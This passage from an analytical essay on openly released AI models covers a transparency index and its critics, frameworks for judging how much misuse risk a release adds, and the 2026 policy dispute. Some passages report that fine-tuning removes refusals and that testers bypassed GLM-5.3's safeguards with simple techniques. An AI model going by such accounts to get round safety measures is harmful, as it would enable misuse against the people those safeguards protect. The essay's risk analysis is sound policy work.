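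But Writer was less transparent about training data, which matters most to Liang's scientific argument. It earned only two of the five points on data properties. IBM was the only company to describe its data in enough detail for others to replicate it, and the only one to give outsiders access. IBM's point for access doesn't mean the public can see the data, because the indicator requires only that "a third-party" have direct access, and an auditor would count. None of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed train-test overlap, although Zhang and colleagues had asked for this. Companies can therefore be much more transparent without releasing their models, but none has yet shown that disclosure alone gives researchers what a fully open model would.

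IBM's openness may also be hard to copy for companies building the most advanced models. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost 10 million dollars, a tiny sum by the standards of the largest developers. Wan and colleagues note that the models thought to have used the most computation come from the developers who disclose the least about how much they used. Google told them that publishing its figures could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its approach. This fits Liang's view that competition makes companies secretive. IBM is therefore weak evidence that a company competing to build the best model could be as open, and Marin can't show that either because it doesn't have a product to protect.

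### The case against the index

Some of the harshest criticism came from supporters of open models. Soon after the first edition, Lambert and three co-authors published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023) on the blog of EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia. They argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Its indicators included appeals against account suspensions and the number of people a model affects. These suit a company that runs a service, but a research group that posts weights online has no accounts to suspend and usually can't know who uses the model.

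Their main example was BLOOMZ, a model from a large research collaboration that the index attributed to Hugging Face. They counted more than ten questions that didn't apply to it and several points that the index team had withheld even though the information was in the project's paper or licence. By their count, it deserved a score of 85. All of them had worked on the project or belonged to institutions that took part, and they acknowledged this stake.

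They also objected that releasing weights and data, which they considered central to transparency, earned only three of 100 points. The FMTI team replied that developers who publish weights also score on six indicators related to access and updates. The critics pointed out that GPT-4 had earned five of those six without publishing any weights. The team also said it would award the points for the user data questions if a developer stated that it didn't store or sell such data. The critics thought it unfair to penalize researchers for not denying something nobody suspected them of.

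The critics were largely right about the weighting, and the 2025 edition only partly fixes it. Four of its indicators directly reward open weights, access to data, replicable data and published training code, and three more require developers to publish the code and prompts behind their evaluations. The new edition also addresses another of the critics' complaints: a developer that rents its computers can now earn points for energy use by saying that it lacks the figure and naming who has it. Lambert helped review the new indicators. Marin would probably do well on the questions about data and computation, but it would struggle with many of those about customers, enforcement and corporate policy.

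Another of their worries was that companies would learn to write for the test. The companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, compared with 25 for those whose reports the team wrote. Part of the gap may exist because secretive companies don't volunteer, but a company that writes its own report can also add facts that outsiders couldn't have found. For the first time, the team supplied a sample answer for each indicator, and IBM followed the format of nearly all of them. The sample answer on web crawling includes a crawler's name and where to find opt-out instructions. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that IBM named IBMCrawlerBot and said that websites could opt out through robots.txt, a standard file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. IBM's answer gives real information, and the common format makes companies easier to compare. It also means that a low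 score may partly reflect a lack of staff time.

A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a company earns the point for publishing a risk evaluation whether the results are reassuring or alarming.

The team has its own interests. Liang advocates openness and has ties to Together AI, and CRFM and HAI have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. Wan and colleagues state that these partnerships did not affect the results. The team publishes its reasons for each score, so readers can check them. It also emphasizes how little DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba disclose, which it probably would not do if its aim were to promote open weights.

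### Influence on law

Wan and colleagues report that policymakers drew on the 2023 index for the transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act and for the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. This is the team's own account, and they don't identify which provisions came from the index. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was also one of 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice, which gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act.

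The Act obliges developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the team designed its 2025 indicators to match the EU's template for that summary. Wan and colleagues expect this duty to raise scores from 2026 onward. It applies even to developers that haven't signed the code, which matters because IBM was the only one of the five open-weight developers to have signed by December 2025. They note that the Act otherwise requires little public disclosure. Researchers would learn more from a summary than from what most companies disclose now, but they could not search it for a leaked test question or use it to retrain the model.

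## Does fully open release make misuse more likely?

Attackers can do little with facts about a model, but they can use the model itself if its weights are published. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early and detailed case for withholding some weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had brought substantial net benefits up to then. But they expected that some models would soon be able to help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and they thought the risks of releasing those models might outweigh the benefits.

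The argument that open release makes misuse more likely rests on how little a developer can do once the weights are public. The developer can't recall them, see what people do with copies on their own machines, or keep safeguards in place. Anyone with some expertise and computing power can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) until it stops refusing harmful requests or gains a harmful skill. Tests before release therefore don't establish what modified copies will do.

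Seger and colleagues thought a model that is too dangerous to release today might become safe to release once society has better defences, and they did not call for a permanent ban. In the meantime, they recommended staged release and special access for researchers and auditors. They also wanted standards that cover the risk of each combination of components, which matters for Marin because it releases all of them.

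Thinking Machines, which releases open-weight models, now accepts much of this argument. It doesn't treat a model's refusals as a lasting safeguard, because users can train them away. It suggests an intermediate stage, where the developer keeps the weights on its own servers but lets customers fine-tune the model there. Customers get most of the benefits of openness, and the developer can still monitor them and cut off access. A project that stopped at that stage would be giving up full openness.

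### How much risk does a release add?

How far this counts against a particular release depends on what attackers could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference marginal risk: the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already allow. Liang is one of the paper's 25 authors. They propose assessing each kind of misuse in six steps:

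1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added harm, perhaps with the help of AI.
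6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They work through two examples, the first of which is automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders could use the same tools and pay outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. It was also unclear whether a closed service would stop such users, since a request to find flaws in a program may be legitimate. The researchers judged the marginal risk to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly shift the balance toward attackers.

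The second example is fake intimate images of real people. People made these with Photoshop long before open models existed, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. But open image models made it much easier for non-experts to create images of a specific person. Developers of closed models can block such requests, while users of open models can easily remove the block and run the model on a laptop or phone. The paper concludes that open models pose considerable marginal risk, that victims have already been harmed, and that stopping distribution of the images is more promising than controlling the models.

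They then applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One of the six was Seger and colleagues' paper, which in their assessment gave no evidence of marginal risk from cyberattacks. They point out that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish on its own whether open models have made things worse.

Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework covers only known kinds of misuse. They don't use it to weigh a release's benefits against its risks or to account for the downsides of withholding a model, and it doesn't get developers to coordinate with the platforms where harmful content spreads. They set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over. Because they define an open model by its weights, they don't assess whether publishing the data and code adds any risk.

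### What has changed since 2024

Liang's claim in his 2024 interview with Air Street Press closely follows this paper. He said there was "little compelling evidence" that open models increased marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. He added that people should monitor this because it could change. The claim was reasonable at the time, and the word "most" allows for the fake images as an exception.

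Liang's case on misuse has held up poorly for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Within about five months, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with strong abilities of the same kind. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic and got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This weakens Liang's reply that testers routinely defeat closed models' safeguards within hours, at least for simple attacks.

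Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but government institutes have reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's abilities. Fasano and colleagues quote the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm has recorded for an openly available model.

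These tests measure what a model can do, but real attacks require more than that. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes how the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to create a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it with Firefox. He points out that an attacker would still have to complete several other steps before harming anyone. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that little seemed to have changed since GLM-5.3's release, and that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked. "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, followed. He largely stands by his view but is now "nervous" about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

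Supporters of open models can also point to earlier false alarms. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* notes that fears about open weights arose when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that they subsided both times. Those fears concerned much weaker models, so this history is only mildly reassuring about GLM-5.3.

It is also hard to know how much harm open models have done. When someone misuses a closed model, the developer may notice. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found and blocked five worrying cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Nobody can compile a report like that about models running on private machines. A lack of documented misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones, and waiting for compelling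 evidence may mean waiting until after a serious attack.

There is less public evidence on biology, and it is more reassuring. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Models have improved a great deal since then. More recently, Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models before releasing them. It ran internal evaluations, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. Even these versions gave no more help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks than existing open-weight models did.

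But that comparison doesn't reveal how much help the existing models give. If each developer only has to match what is already available, the baseline rises with each release and the total risk can grow without anyone's model seeming to add much. Write *R*₀ for the original level of risk and *g* for the proportion that each release adds. After *n* releases the total is

*R*ₙ = *R*₀(1 + *g*)ⁿ

If each release raises the risk of misuse by 5 percent, which a developer might reasonably call immaterial, the risk doubles after about 15 releases. These figures are illustrative, and many releases probably add no risk. Thinking Machines says that not advancing the frontier of dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

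Marginal risk is still the right measure for a single developer deciding whether to release a single model. Withholding a weak model does little good when attackers can download GLM-5.3. A government also has to consider the whole series of releases, which requires a fixed baseline. Kapoor and colleagues' framework permits one because it includes comparisons with hypothetical alternatives as well as with the status quo.

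### What data, code and public training add

Someone who wants to misuse an existing model has little need for its training data. Few groups could afford to rebuild Marin's 535B model from scratch, but fine-tuning the finished weights would cost a tiny fraction as much. People can readily alter a model once they have it, as Marin's experience with Snowball shows. According to Feuer, the project's records cover more than 100 post-trained versions. Harshit Varma, an outside contributor, made Snowball better at working in a computer terminal, which is useful to both programmers and attackers.

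Published recipes could matter more for people who want to train their own models. Hall reports that the design of Marin's 129-billion-parameter model was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as the earlier Delphi recipe, and 3.6 times as fast in practice on Google's chips. Anyone can copy that design, including a state-backed laboratory that is short of chips. The leading laboratories probably have comparable methods already, so groups further behind benefit most. Liang values this effect when he argues for spreading control over AI, but Marin can't choose which groups benefit.

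Training in public also makes it harder to decide privately about safety. A closed laboratory that discovers a dangerous ability halfway through a run can stop, investigate and tell only the people who need to know. If an open project stops a run, everyone following it can see that something has happened. The project also can't take back any checkpoints it has already published. The problem is more serious in biology. Gonzalo Benegas, who works on the genome model MarinDNA, told Bushwick (2026), in *Meet Our Team*, that his team had developed it in the open from the first day and that it felt right not to hold back results. Under that practice, anyone who thinks a result could be dangerous has to object before the experiment, because there is no later review.

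Preregistering forecasts, as Marin does, could give outsiders some warning that a model could help with misuse. A project could announce in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what result would stop a release, and outsiders could then hold it to those commitments. But Marin's existing forecasts cover loss and some ordinary test scores, which are poor guides to whether a model can help with an attack.

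The strongest safety use of open data is filtering. If a model isn't trained on the most hazardous documents, it may lack knowledge that fine-tuning alone can't easily restore. Thinking Machines thinks this could work in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific protocols, conditions and results that a model is unlikely to infer. It cites two 2025 papers, *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and colleagues and another by Chen and colleagues. Removing documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats lowered performance on tests of harmful abilities and left unrelated abilities intact.

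Filtering has limits, as Thinking Machines acknowledges. A capable model might infer what the developer removed, and dangerous technical knowledge is hard to separate from ordinary technical knowledge. A user could also paste a hazardous paper into the prompt. Filtering probably works less well against cyberattacks than against biological misuse, because finding a flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it.

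Anyone can search a fully open model's training data for documents that the filter should have removed, rather than having to trust the developer's description of the filter, as with an ordinary open-weight model. But this openness also helps attackers. Marin builds on datasets that other organizations have published, so if it removed the hazardous documents, anyone could identify them by comparing the data before and after filtering. An attacker could then train the finished model on those documents. How well filtered models resist this further training therefore matters more for fully open projects than for others, because attackers wouldn't have to find the missing documents themselves.

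### Marin's own precautions

Marin does not appear to have published a safety policy, tests for dangerous abilities or a rule for when it would withhold a model. Held's account of the data pipeline lists no filter for hazardous material. The pipeline already labels documents by topic and removes those that match the benchmarks, so the team has much of what it would need to build such a filter.

Reviewers could raise a safety objection before approving a full experiment, but the requirements in Marin's guidelines concern whether the experiment is informative.

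No critic seems to have singled out Marin as a misuse risk. Its marginal risk is probably very low at present, because Snowball trails similar open-weight models and anyone who wants help with an attack can use GLM-5.3. But Marin is trying to catch up with the stronger models, and it would be in a better position if it settled its release rules before it had a model that might not meet them.

*Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 review of open-weight policy, found that developers' safety practices differ widely and that there is no commonly adopted standard for when to release an advanced model. Marin would therefore have little to copy from if it set its own standard. The review proposes tiers of access that depend on the results of risk assessments.

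### The dispute over restrictions

In July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, turned this into a political dispute. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The industry responded with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies among the signatories. They include Open Athena and Liang's company, Together AI.

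The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands. The letter is mostly about weights, but it also asks the government to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, which would directly help projects like Marin.

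Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) covers the accusation that Anthropic wanted to protect its closed-model business from competition. Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated banning open weights. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals or terrorists. His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States, which could happen whether or not they publish the weights. He therefore favours tighter controls on chips and action against companies that copy American models on an industrial scale.

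To address misuse, he proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He doubts that wide access generally favours defenders, because he fears that a capable model could quickly help someone weaponize a virus, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. The letter's argument about defenders is more plausible for software, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, though many users install the fix late or never.

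Amodei and the signatories disagree less than the argument in July suggested. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and they support testing and protections against demonstrated harms. The two sides differ on whether a developer should have to pass a test before releasing a model. Amodei welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models built by startups and universities. Marin would probably qualify now, but it would lose the exemption if it reached the frontier.

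The European Union already uses a threshold, based on computation. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model presumptively poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties but not from these. At about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, Marin's 535B run used a quarter of the threshold. With the same number of active parameters, Marin would reach it at

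10²⁵ / (6 × 23 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.2 × 10¹³ tokens,

or about 72 trillion, four times as many as it used.

The threshold becomes a less reliable guide to capability as training improves. If the 6.7-fold gain that Hall reports also held for the 535B model, matching that model with the older Delphi recipe would have taken about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model as capable as those above it.
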